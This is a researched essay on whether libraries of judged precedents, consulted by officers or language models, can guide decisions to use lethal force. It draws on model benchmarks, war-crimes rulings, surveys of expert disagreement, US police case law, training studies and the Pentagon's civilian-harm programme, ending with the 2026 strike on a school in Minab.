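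A typical test scenario might read: "An officer can bomb a house where a rocket commander was seen four days ago, but several families may live there." The writer has already picked out the commander, the age of the sighting and the families from a file that may run to hundreds of pages. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work and testing the model on the rest. Such tests leave open the central question about case libraries, because a model can't look for precedents about stale intelligence until it has noticed that the intelligence is stale. A model could score well on these scenarios and still miss a line in the full file that should have stopped the strike.

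Kilov and colleagues tried to test this ability directly in 2025. On scenarios from earlier research, six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did as well as ordinary people or better. The researchers then wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several of the models were significantly worse than people at finding the relevant ones.

A test of newer models gave a more encouraging result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else, and compared the new lists with the originals. On a scale of similarity in meaning where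 1 is identical, each model averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged about 0.61. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but had much less effect on what the features were about.

This is good evidence that current models are not easily distracted, but weaker evidence that they notice everything important, because the score is an average over all the features in a list and a single omission barely affects it. Suppose a model lists ten features, then leaves one out when the case is noisy. If the other nine still match at 0.86 and the missing one's nearest match is only 0.60, the average is 0.83, well within the range the researchers reported. The model would therefore pass the test even if the missing feature was the white flag, an omission that would lead to the man's death.

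The researchers warn that a model could score well by producing the same generic list for every case, and that skill with written cases may not carry over to practice. GPT-5.4 also wrote the cases, which may make them easier for models than a file assembled by tired soldiers.

### Tests on the law of war

There seem to be few tests of language models on the law of war, and the available ones measure compliance with rules, not the use of past cases. *WARBENCH* (2026) scores models on 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent for compliance and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5 per cent. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on equipment in the field, scored 31.0 per cent. The difference would matter if a drone lost its radio link and had to rely on the model it carried.

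Disproportionate force was the most common violation, accounting for 38 per cent of all violations across the models. Even the leading models sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing objectives. Location also affected the models' behaviour. A casuist would say they failed to treat like cases alike, because none of them refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, although those scenarios were just as violent as others in the test.

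*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts the targets that models choose in simulated conflicts. It classes choosing a purely civilian target as a clear breach of the law. Choosing a target with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station that also supplies a base, may be lawful, depending on proportionality. The count of these dual-use targets therefore measures how often a model makes choices that require judgment, but not how well it judges.

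A direct test of a case library would give a model an unedited mission file and a large set of past strikes with the verdicts hidden. Some of the strikes would closely resemble the new one but differ in the respect that decides the verdict, as the airliner differed from the fighter. Researchers would then compare the precedents the model picked with those that experienced commanders and military lawyers picked for the same file. The test would be useful only to the extent that the commanders and lawyers agreed with each other.

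## Is there an agreed body of judged cases on killing in war?

It makes sense to test a model's choice of precedents against those of commanders and military lawyers only if the commanders and lawyers largely agree with each other. A case library depends on the same agreement, because its verdicts have to come from people. Courts are the obvious source, since they hear evidence from both sides and publish their reasons.

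### From honest judgment to reasonable judgment

In the autumn of 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway, and believed that Soviet troops were close behind. His army drove out the inhabitants and destroyed their houses to deny the pursuers shelter. The pursuit he feared never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge in the Hostages case. The judges accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in hindsight, but asked only whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" on the conditions as they appeared to him then.

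Courts and armies still follow the principle that a commander should be judged on what he knew at the time. But the Finnmark charge was about burned houses and expelled people, so the ruling doesn't help decide how many deaths a commander may accept. It also leaves unclear how careless an honest commander may be. The tribunal also thought that an occupying army could lawfully execute hostages under strict conditions, although it convicted Rendulic and other generals over killings in the Balkans. That part of the judgment is now obsolete, because the Fourth Geneva Convention banned hostage-taking altogether a year later.

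In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the ICTY trial judges expected more of a commander than an honest belief. Galić had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years, and their snipers and gunners attacked the city's civilians. To assess proportionality, the judges asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of what he could know, could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. If the officer at the house near the market sincerely believes that the building is almost empty, he might pass the Nuremberg test. He would probably fail this one, because his own staff know of at least one family inside and nobody has tried to count the other occupants.

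The judges in Galić's case also rejected an earlier trial chamber's description of the crime as targeting civilians when military necessity did not justify it, because the treaty forbids attacks on civilians without any exception for necessity. They held that an attacker still has his duties when a defender fails to keep civilians away from military targets, so the lives of the families at the house count no less because the rocket commander chose to sleep among them.

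One incident in the trial did involve weighing soldiers against civilians. In June 1993 two shells hit a football tournament in a Sarajevo suburb, where about 200 people were watching, many of them children. A significant number of soldiers were there too. The judges held that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be excessive even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers. This is close to a paradigm case, and an officer could use it. But the judges' test requires a reasonable person to decide what is "excessive" without a definition, and that was the word that needed explaining.

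### A figure that did not survive appeal

In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region from Serb rebels, and its artillery shelled the town of Knin. The ICTY tried the general in charge, Ante Gotovina, and in 2011 the trial judges found that the shelling had been unlawful. To tell aimed fire from indiscriminate fire, they accepted that shells landing within 200 metres of a military target might have been aimed at it, and treated shells landing farther away as evidence of an attack on the town itself.

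A distance is much easier to store and apply than a word like "excessive". But the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at 200 metres, and in 2012 the appeal judges unanimously rejected the figure and did not replace it. They acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two.

The trial judges had also considered an attack that resembles the one on the house. Croatian guns about 25 kilometres away fired twelve shells at an apartment building in Knin where the rebel leader, Milan Martić, lived. The trial judges thought the chance of hitting him was slight and the risk to other residents and passers-by was excessive. The appeal judges objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage and had made no findings about the resulting damage or casualties. An officer looking for a precedent on bombing a leader at home would find that one court had condemned a very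 similar attack, and that a higher court had overturned that finding without deciding whether the attack was proportionate.

### The Israeli ruling on targeted killing

Two human rights groups asked Israel's Supreme Court to ban the army's policy of planned killings of members of armed groups in the occupied territories. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government* (2006), Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch held that customary law neither always forbids such killings nor always permits them. They required the army to examine each case beforehand and required an independent investigation afterwards.

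Under Barak's opinion, the army needs strong and convincing information about who the man is and what he does before it may kill him. It may not kill him if it could arrest him, unless an arrest would put soldiers in too much danger. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. The court also ruled on whether a fighter is a lawful target at home. A committed member of an armed group who rests only between attacks remains a target while he rests. Someone who joined in once and then left is protected again. On this reading, the officer may treat the rocket commander as a target if the commander is still involved in firing rockets.

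The court gave two examples of proportionality but no formula. Soldiers may shoot a sniper who is firing from his porch, even if a neighbour is hit, but they may not bomb the building from the air if scores of residents and passers-by would be harmed. JUSTICE, a legal magazine, quotes the court's admission that the balance is difficult and must also be decided case by case. The strike on the house falls between these examples. It resembles the forbidden one because the officer would use a bomb and the commander is not firing at anyone. But it might kill six people rather than scores, and a man who runs a rocket crew may be more dangerous than one sniper.

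These rulings come from a military tribunal, a United Nations court and a national court, none of which binds the others. A common-law judge who is unsure which precedent governs can look at the hierarchy of courts, but an army that put all four cases in its library would have to decide for itself how much authority each one has.

### Why courts supply so few verdicts on proportionality

Proportionality has seldom decided a war-crimes case by itself. Prosecutors tend to choose the clearest crimes, which are deliberate attacks on civilians. The ICTY judges in Galić's case held that an apparently disproportionate attack may be evidence that civilians were the real target. Once a court draws that inference, it does not need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. To assess the military advantage, a court would also need the attacker's plans and intelligence, which armies rarely publish.

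A strike can also be unlawful without being criminal. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander commits a crime only if he knows that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive", but the rule he is supposed to follow forbids excessive harm even when the excess is not clear. An acquittal may therefore mean that a strike broke the rule but did not meet the threshold for a crime. An editor who filed every acquittal under "permitted" would add strikes to the library that no court had approved.

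States knew the proportionality rule was vague when they adopted it. Sari (2025), in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, recounts the negotiations of the 1970s. Some governments opposed writing the rule down because it would in effect permit attacks that kill civilians. Others thought it too uncertain and wanted it narrowed or deleted. A third group feared abuse but considered a total ban unrealistic, since soldiers and civilians are so often close together. The negotiators agreed only after tying the rule to duties of precaution.

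Lawyers still disagree about which cases the rule covers. Luigi Daniele argues that civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. He would call an attack indiscriminate, whatever its military advantage, if it is expected to hit at least as many civilians as military targets. On that view, a bomb expected to kill one commander and a family of five is unlawful. Sari answers that "incidental" describes any harm that is an undesired by-product of an attack on a military target, however large, and that state practice supports this reading. The family's deaths would then have to be weighed against the military advantage.

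They also disagree about what the target would be. If fighters use one flat on an upper floor, Sari treats the entire building as the military target, because the flat can't stand without the rest. The people inside still count as civilians, but the loss of the other families' homes would apparently not count as damage to civilian property, whereas it would if each flat were a separate object. Two people recording the same strike could therefore enter different totals for the harm.

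### Putting two scenarios to experts and officers

If courts have decided few of these cases, an army could ask experts to judge some. Daniel Statman, a philosopher who helped draft the Israeli army's ethical code, and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who studies public policy, tried this with three colleagues. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts on the law or ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. All read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

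Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues judged the answers by three criteria in *Unreliable protection* (2020). Convergence means different experts give reasonably similar answers. Sensitivity means the answers change when something relevant changes, such as the importance of the target. Robustness means irrelevant influences have little effect on the answers. Answers can meet one criterion and fail another. If one officer would accept two deaths to destroy a minor target and four to destroy a major one, while another would accept 20 and 40, both are sensitive to the target's importance, but their answers are far from converging.

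The academics and officers understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract and, unlike the laypeople, did well on sensitivity to the relevant considerations. Training or experience therefore seems to teach people which considerations matter, but neither the academics nor the officers converged on a verdict to a reasonable degree. Statman and colleagues conclude that proportionality does not reliably protect civilians, even when an army is trying to obey it.

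The Israel Democracy Institute reports large differences between Americans and non-Americans among both the academics and the officers surveyed. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American ones. Statman told the institute that Israeli officers were far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", but the only foreign officers in the sample were American. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia had predicted that a human rights lawyer and a combat commander would value lives and military gains differently. These results suggest that two officers of the same rank might also value them differently. Officers' survey answers may also differ from what they approve in a war.

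This is especially awkward for casuistry, which reasons from cases. The American commission on medical research agreed on cases but not on principles. Statman's experts shared an understanding of the principle and still disagreed about the cases. If their pattern holds for killing in war generally, a casuist who starts from verdicts on doubtful strikes is relying on judgments that are less certain than the principle.

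The comparison is not quite fair, because the commissioners argued together for years, while Statman's participants answered alone. Officers' views might converge if they had to agree on a verdict. Another study gives some reason to doubt that merely telling people what others think would be enough.

In six studies, Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler put similar questions to the public in Israel and the United States (*Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments*). Petrova's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) describes the usual scenario, in which a country fighting in self-defence prepares to strike an enemy headquarters in a populated area. Participants stated the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. People on the right accepted more deaths than people on the left, whether the enemy was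 a real rival, a strategic partner or an invented country. The weight people gave to preventing harm and treating everyone fairly best explained this difference.

In the last of the six studies, the researchers showed participants data suggesting that their own political side either strongly opposed civilian casualties or largely accepted them. The participants changed their minds about what their side thought, but not about how many deaths were acceptable. They were ordinary citizens who were shown opinions without reasons, so officers reading well-argued cases might respond differently. Still, a library that only reported how many others had approved a strike would probably not lead its readers to agree.

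### How damaging is the disagreement?

The study had plenty of participants but only two scenarios, which are too few to represent war. To learn where agreement breaks down, a researcher would need to test many situations, from the ammunition dump with a farmer nearby to the refugee camp. Experts might agree almost completely at both ends of that range. The committee on the Yugoslav campaign expected reasonable commanders to agree in many clear cases, and nothing in the experiment contradicts that. But this reply defends agreement only in the easy cases, where an officer least needs help.

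Asking for a number may also exaggerate the disagreement. One person might set the limit at five civilian deaths and another at 40, yet both would forbid a strike expected to kill 100 civilians and allow one expected to kill nobody. Sulitzeanu-Kenan described the difficulty of setting a limit to the Israel Democracy Institute as a missing coefficient. Nobody can say what number to multiply a target's military value by to get the permitted number of deaths.

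People with different coefficients can still agree on comparisons. Suppose a strict officer has a k of 1 and a lenient officer has a k of 5. Strike P would kill six civilians to destroy a target worth 2 units, and strike Q would kill eight to destroy a target worth 4. The strict officer's limits are two and four deaths, so he forbids both strikes. The lenient officer's limits are ten and 20, so he allows both. They still agree that P is harder to justify, because it would kill three civilians per unit of value and Q would kill two.

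If real experts are like this, a library could store their comparisons even though it couldn't store their verdicts. The finding on sensitivity gives this some support, since experts' answers moved with the relevant factors. But the two officers agree about P and Q only because they put the same value on the targets, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls military value a matter of subjective judgment too. If the lenient officer thought Q's target was also worth only 2, he would count four lives per unit for Q and reverse the ranking. An experiment that asked officers to rank strikes instead of naming limits could show how often this happens.

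Stored verdicts from both officers could contradict each other, as some trade-secret decisions do. Suppose the strict officer forbade a strike on a certain kind of target because it would kill three civilians, and the lenient one allowed a strike on the same kind of target that would kill six. A new strike expected to kill five would kill more civilians than the forbidden one and fewer than the allowed one, so the two precedents require opposite answers.

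There is some encouraging evidence from another field on the remaining criterion, robustness. *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis* (van Aaken and Sarel, 2022) examines a method that courts in many countries use to decide whether a measure that limits people's rights is constitutional. Van Aaken and Sarel gave administrative judges, law students and students of other subjects the same legal cases described in different ways. The judges' conclusions hardly changed with the description, which suggests that legal training and experience can protect people against loaded wording. An account in which the rocket commander "hid behind" his neighbours might sway such a judge less than it would sway a layman.

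The same judges were susceptible to other psychological effects in decisions that did not involve proportionality, so the method may have protected them, rather than anything about the judges themselves. The constitutional test also differs from the one in war. A court asks whether a measure serves a proper aim, whether a milder one would do, and whether the burden is justified, and it has months to answer. Judges who are never swayed by wording can also still disagree with each other.

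### From verdicts to the character of the officer

A sequel, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), argues from the experiment that experts who disagree so widely about what the principle means in practice can hardly offer practical guidance, and that we should look at proportionality through virtue ethics instead. The question about the house would then be less whether six deaths exceed some limit than whether the officer decides as a decent and prudent soldier would. Such a soldier would want to know how many families live there, would accept some danger to himself or his troops to spare them, and would not exaggerate the target's value to get the answer he wanted.

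Virtue ethics makes good sense of a case in which two conscientious officers reach different decisions. If neither was callous or careless, we may not have to call one of them a wrongdoer. It also fits what Aristotle says about particulars. But it does not remove the disagreement, since the officers in the experiment presumably included many decent and prudent people and still reached different answers. Either good character permits a range of answers, in which case the families' safety depends on which good officer is on duty, or some of the officers lacked practical wisdom and we need a way to tell which. For Aristotle, the person with practical wisdom sets the standard, but we can't identify that person from the experiment.

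Some lawyers reach a similar position without talking about virtue. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes that, because there is no agreed number, armies should concentrate on the procedure before an attack and the investigation after it. Sari also thinks it would be better to strengthen the law on precautions. Procedure is easier to check than character, but an army can follow every step and still kill too many people.

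### What an army could store

The few clear verdicts are worth keeping. They include the rule that necessity never justifies targeting civilians, the case of the football crowd in Sarajevo, and the Israeli court's pair of examples about the sniper and the bombed building. An officer could compare a doubtful strike with them, and a machine that got one of them wrong would have a serious fault. But they leave most doubtful strikes undecided.

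In doubtful cases, reasons would be more useful than verdicts, because experts agree more about what matters than about the outcome. The 200-metre standard shows the risk of storing a figure without its reasons. When the appeal judges asked where the figure came from, they found no reasoning in the judgment that they could examine or adjust. An entry for the house should record what the staff knew about the families, what they did to find out more, why they thought the commander dangerous, and why they rejected a raid. A later officer could use this record even if he would have decided differently.

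The library could also record disagreement. Suppose ten experienced officers each name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept to kill the rocket commander, and their answers are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 15. Eight of them would allow a strike expected to kill two people, four would allow one expected to kill six, and none would allow one expected to kill 20. Recording this spread is more honest than recording a single verdict, and it lets an officer see whether his peers agree about a strike like the one he is considering.

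A range is easy to misuse, however. The probabilists let a man follow any opinion that a serious scholar had defended. Similarly, an officer who wanted to bomb the house could cite the four colleagues who would accept six deaths. The army would need a rule for death tolls on which the officers disagree, for example that an officer must wait or refer the decision to a superior. It would also have to choose the ten officers, and the experiment suggests that ten Americans and ten Israelis would produce different ranges. Even then, an officer couldn't apply the range to the house until somebody found out whether one family or five lived there.

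## Do recorded cases guide the people who use lethal force?

An army could record its officers' reasons and the full range of their answers, yet find that nobody used them. American policing offers a long test of whether judged cases reach the people they are meant to guide. Courts have ruled on police shootings under the same constitutional standard since the 1980s, and they assume that officers learn from the rulings.

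### Garner, Graham and the search for a matching case

In 1974 a Memphis policeman shot Edward Garner, a 15-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The policeman was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed, but Tennessee let its police use whatever force they needed to stop a fleeing felon. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an officer may not kill an unarmed, harmless suspect just to stop him from getting away. An officer may shoot if he has probable cause to believe the suspect threatens serious physical harm to the officer or to others, and he should give a warning where he can.

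Four years later, *Graham v. Connor* set a test for every kind of force. Courts ask whether the force was reasonable from the point of view of an officer on the scene. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or running away.

These rulings tell an officer what to consider, but except in obvious cases, someone who sues him for damages has to find an earlier decision on very similar facts. Under a doctrine called qualified immunity, an officer is liable only if he broke law that was "clearly established" when he acted. The Court reasons that officers deserve fair notice.

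The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brosseau v. Haugen* (2004) shows how closely a recorded case has to match a new one. Rochelle Brosseau, a police officer in Washington State, chased Kenneth Haugen to a Jeep in his mother's driveway. He was wanted on a drug warrant. She broke the window and hit him with her gun, but he started the engine, and she shot him in the back. She said she feared for officers nearby on foot and for people in cars in his path. Haugen survived and sued.

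The appeals court thought *Garner* and *Graham* had given Brosseau enough warning. The Supreme Court found both too general and turned to three earlier decisions. In two of them, courts had approved of shooting at drivers whose escape endangered other people. In the third, an officer had suddenly stepped in front of a car that was just starting, and the court thought the danger might not have justified shooting. The justices wrote that none of the three "squarely governs" Haugen's case, so Brosseau had immunity. They did not decide whether she had been right to shoot. They also set aside five decisions made after the shooting, since she could not have known of them. Justice Stevens dissented because he thought *Garner* had made the law clear. Haugen had threatened nobody, he reasoned, and the only danger was that he might hit someone by accident as he drove off.

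The Supreme Court's decision in *Kisela v. Hughes* (2018) depended on a single precedent. Police in Tucson answered a call about a woman hacking at a tree with a knife. They saw Amy Hughes come out of a house with a kitchen knife and stop about six feet from her roommate. They told her to drop it twice in quick succession. Officer Andrew Kisela then fired four times through a fence and seriously wounded her. The roommate said she had never felt threatened. The Court gave Kisela immunity.

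Sotomayor's dissent in *Kisela v. Hughes* (2018) argued *a fortiori* from an earlier case. An appeals court had already condemned an officer for firing beanbag rounds at Deorle, a disturbed man who had shouted threats and brandished a hatchet, then thrown it away. Hughes was much calmer than Deorle, yet Officer Kisela shot her with real bullets. By Sotomayor's account, the majority replied that Hughes had a large knife, stood within striking distance of another person and ignored orders. Deorle had put his weapons down when told to.

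The justices considered the same precedent but disagreed about how to describe Hughes. In the formal models of precedent, a knife in the hand is a new factor in the officer's favour, so the earlier ruling no longer settles the case. Sotomayor disputed whether that factor was present, arguing that Hughes was holding a household tool at her side and may not have heard the orders.

In those models, the decision is open when no precedent settles a case, but under qualified immunity the officer wins. Since 2009, courts have also been able to grant immunity without deciding whether the force was lawful, so an unusual shooting may leave no ruling to guide the next officer. One federal judge summed up the position as "Heads defendants win, tails plaintiffs lose." As a result, precedent grows most slowly for the kinds of shooting that have the fewest rulings.

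### What Californian officers learn

In *Qualified Immunity's Boldest Lie*, Schwartz (2021) tested the assumption that officers know these rulings. She examined hundreds of use-of-force policies, training outlines and other materials that California police receive. Department manuals stated the standards from *Garner* and *Graham* but rarely mentioned a decision that applied them. More than three-quarters of 329 training outlines cited no such decision.

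The remaining outlines mostly cited a case to support another general point, such as that an officer need not use the least force possible if the force he uses is reasonable. They did not indicate that trainers explained what had happened in the case. City and district attorneys did not appear to teach the cases either. A few email newsletters summarised new rulings, but their coverage of force was patchy and officers did not have to read them. Officers regularly practised applying the principles to hypothetical situations, but the outlines did not link these to real cases.

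Schwartz argues that better teaching could not save the doctrine. The federal appeals court that covers California has issued hundreds of decisions on excessive force, and there would never be time to teach them all. She also doubts that officers would recall a ruling in a fast, frightening encounter. A judge in New Mexico likewise wrote that it "strains credulity" to imagine an officer comparing the facts with a named case as he approaches a suspect.

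Schwartz's findings show that courts can use a large body of judged cases to decide lawsuits for decades while those cases hardly reach the officers being judged. They don't show that officers are unable to learn from cases, because the departments had scarcely tried to teach any. A training outline is also an imperfect record of a class, since an instructor may tell stories that nobody wrote down. Her doubt about officers' recall is an inference, because she did not test their knowledge or memory, but it fits Klein's finding that fire commanders seldom thought of a particular earlier fire.

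*Garner* seems to have changed what officers did. In 1994 the criminologist Abraham Tennenbaum found that the number of people American police killed fell by about 16 per cent after the ruling. The fall was larger in states whose laws the ruling had made unconstitutional, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. Many big cities had already tightened their own rules, so the ruling's effect is hard to separate from a wider change in policing. The decision could affect a Memphis officer who did not remember the boy on the fence, because his department's policy had changed. The attack on the *Stark* similarly affected later captains through revised rules of engagement.

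When officers learn mainly principles, changing a principle matters more than deciding another case on its particular facts. The U.S. Supreme Court changed a principle in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. Barnes's car began to move, and Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later he fired into the car, although he could not see inside, and killed Barnes.

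The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car, because precedent in their region confined them to the moment of the threat. The appeals judge who wrote the decision in Felix's favour followed that precedent, but he added a separate opinion saying that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered everything that led up to it. All nine justices then rejected the rule. A court must now consider any relevant earlier events, which may make a suspect's behaviour look more or less threatening. The justices left open whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. They did not change the test for clearly established law.

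*Barnes* matters to anyone who stores cases, because they have to choose where each entry starts. If the entry on the house near the market starts when the aircraft arrives, the officer has an hour to make a hard choice. If it starts four days earlier, readers will ask why nobody used the time to count the families. The ruling also weakens older precedents, because a court that approved a shooting after looking at only two seconds may have reached the right result, but later readers can't rely on its reasons.

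### Training with cases

Hypothetical situations are cases too, and three studies have tested what happens when soldiers or police practise on them. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of moral injury among emergency workers, cites an American military survey in Iraq which found that more than 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite having had ethics training. Most soldiers were dissatisfied with the usual slide presentations.

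In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) evaluated a different approach in an infantry brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. Seven or eight months into a 15-month tour in Iraq, the soldiers watched short film scenes and discussed them with their own leaders. According to MDedge, a medical news service, the training lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered legal and ethical ways to resolve dilemmas about non-combatants.

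The researchers anonymously surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 soldiers from the same brigade three months after it. The share who admitted damaging or destroying private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. Almost all of the trained soldiers said the sessions made it clear how to treat non-combatants.

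These are large changes for about an hour of discussion, but the evidence is limited. The study had no comparable brigade that went without the training. The soldiers reported their own conduct, and the sessions had just reminded them which answers their leaders wanted. Combat intensity was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and violence in Iraq was falling during those months, which may explain part of the improvement. The survey also measured only whether soldiers avoided plain wrongs, not how well they judged doubtful cases.

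Military researchers have been slow to follow this up. Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, proposed building ethical scenarios into demanding field exercises so that soldiers would face them while tired and under pressure. In 2026, *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* noted that the effect of scenario training on ethical decisions was still under-researched, and named Warner's study as an exception.

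Research on police has gone further. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, designed a course called ICAT (Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics) for encounters with people in crisis who do not have a gun. Officers discuss videos of real incidents and act out scenarios. They learn to gather information, assess the threat, check what the law and their policy allow, choose an option, and review the result, starting again if necessary. They also learn to use distance and cover to gain time.

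Robin Engel and colleagues evaluated the course in Louisville, Kentucky, and published the results in 2022 as *Assessing the impact of de-escalation training on police behavior*. The department trained its patrol divisions in a random order during 2019, and the divisions not yet trained served as a comparison. After training, officers used force in about 28 per cent fewer incidents. Injuries to members of the public fell by about 26 per cent and injuries to officers by about 36 per cent.

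This design is much stronger than surveying officers before and after a course, and the study measured what officers did on the street. But officers report their own use of force, and training may change what they write down. Police shootings are too rare in one city for the study to show an effect on killing. The course also combined cases with tactics and communication, so nobody can tell how much the cases contributed.

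A trial in Chicago isolates one part of the skill better. In *A Cognitive View of Policing*, Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah randomly assigned 2,070 officers to either a new course or a comparison group. The course taught officers to consider more than one explanation for what they saw, such as whether a man who ignores an order is defiant or deaf. Trained officers later used non-lethal force roughly a quarter less often. This kind of practice could have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who carried on as before after one officer suggested that the approaching aircraft might be an airliner.

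In all three courses, people worked through cases with others, but none of the courses gave them a collection of cases to consult. Schwartz's officers had scenarios too, so scenarios alone may not be enough. The Chicago and Louisville courses taught officers a way of examining a situation and had them use it repeatedly.

### American records of civilian deaths

American forces' closest attempt at a case library is their record of civilian casualties. The early results were poor. In December 2021 the *New York Times* published military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties, most of them from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Azmat Khan, who led the investigation, found that the assessors rarely tried to identify root causes or lessons. None of the assessments included a finding of wrongdoing.

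The same mistakes recurred. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the crew mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's. The Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other things. Navy medical experts had suggested much the same explanation for the downing of Flight 655 in 1988. The people watching the car in Kabul had not learned that lesson, but others may have, since the record doesn't include disasters that trained crews avoided.

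In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, the plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, and drew on nine earlier studies of civilian harm. It created a steering committee, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and posts for specialists in the regional commands. The Army began to build a data platform that would record every incident in a standard form and store it for later use. Under the plan, the Army also reopened a school for "red teams", whose members challenge a plan's assumptions, and the special operations command required training on cognitive bias before deployment. A law already required the department to develop and share lessons about the causes of civilian casualties.

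By February 2025, seven of the objectives were mostly complete and the other four were partly complete. Twelve of 14 parts of the department could show that they had begun to use lessons from past harm. But fourteen parts had difficulty hiring qualified people, and the steering committee did not name who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Only three of ten commands had even partly included the civilian environment in their operational plans. Most of the commands had not carried out strikes recently, so they had a greater need to learn from other people's experience.

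That month two senior officials proposed abolishing or shrinking much of the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced no decision by April 2026, but the work largely stopped. The steering committee did not meet again, specialists left, and the Army withdrew the money for the data platform, which was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires it to have.

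The Joint Staff disputed parts of this, saying that one objective was complete and that commands were still meeting their legal duties. The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff help commands turn the lessons of past incidents into training and guidance more quickly. The Joint Staff partly agreed, but said that it already shared such material and asked for the word "expedite" to be removed. Just Security, a legal website, reports concern about whether the inspector general's office is still politically independent, but this concern gives little reason to doubt a report so critical of the administration.

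The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes the Center's annual report, which the Pentagon had not released. The Center had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of the year. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, a civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. The Center produced a classified study of lessons from the 2025 bombing of Yemen, but an official said the Center was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the strikes themselves.

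While the database lapsed, the Center built a prototype AI assistant that helps staff analyse where civilians are. In one Army exercise, it cut the time for a civilian assessment by 97 per cent. A defence official said that related work with the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, gave civilians a "better layer of protection". That may be true, but the 97 per cent figure measures speed. Checking the accuracy of the faster assessments would require comparing them with records of what happened to the civilians, which the database was supposed to hold.

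In May 2026 the head of Central Command said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions were used in the war with Iran. Airwars, a British group that counts civilian deaths, had recorded hundreds of incidents there. A case library built from the command's files would contain thousands of strikes with no civilian harm listed. An officer looking up similar attacks, or a language model doing it for him, could easily mistake a strike that nobody had checked for one that killed no civilians.

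### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group spent months identifying the victims and named 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations mission also counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

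The Pentagon has published no findings. In March, two officials told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that commanders had still not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an event. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's results the same month. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) confirmed on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the Pentagon published most of its inquiry within two months.

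The available account of the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, gives the most detail. Years earlier, American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the unreleased review named the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

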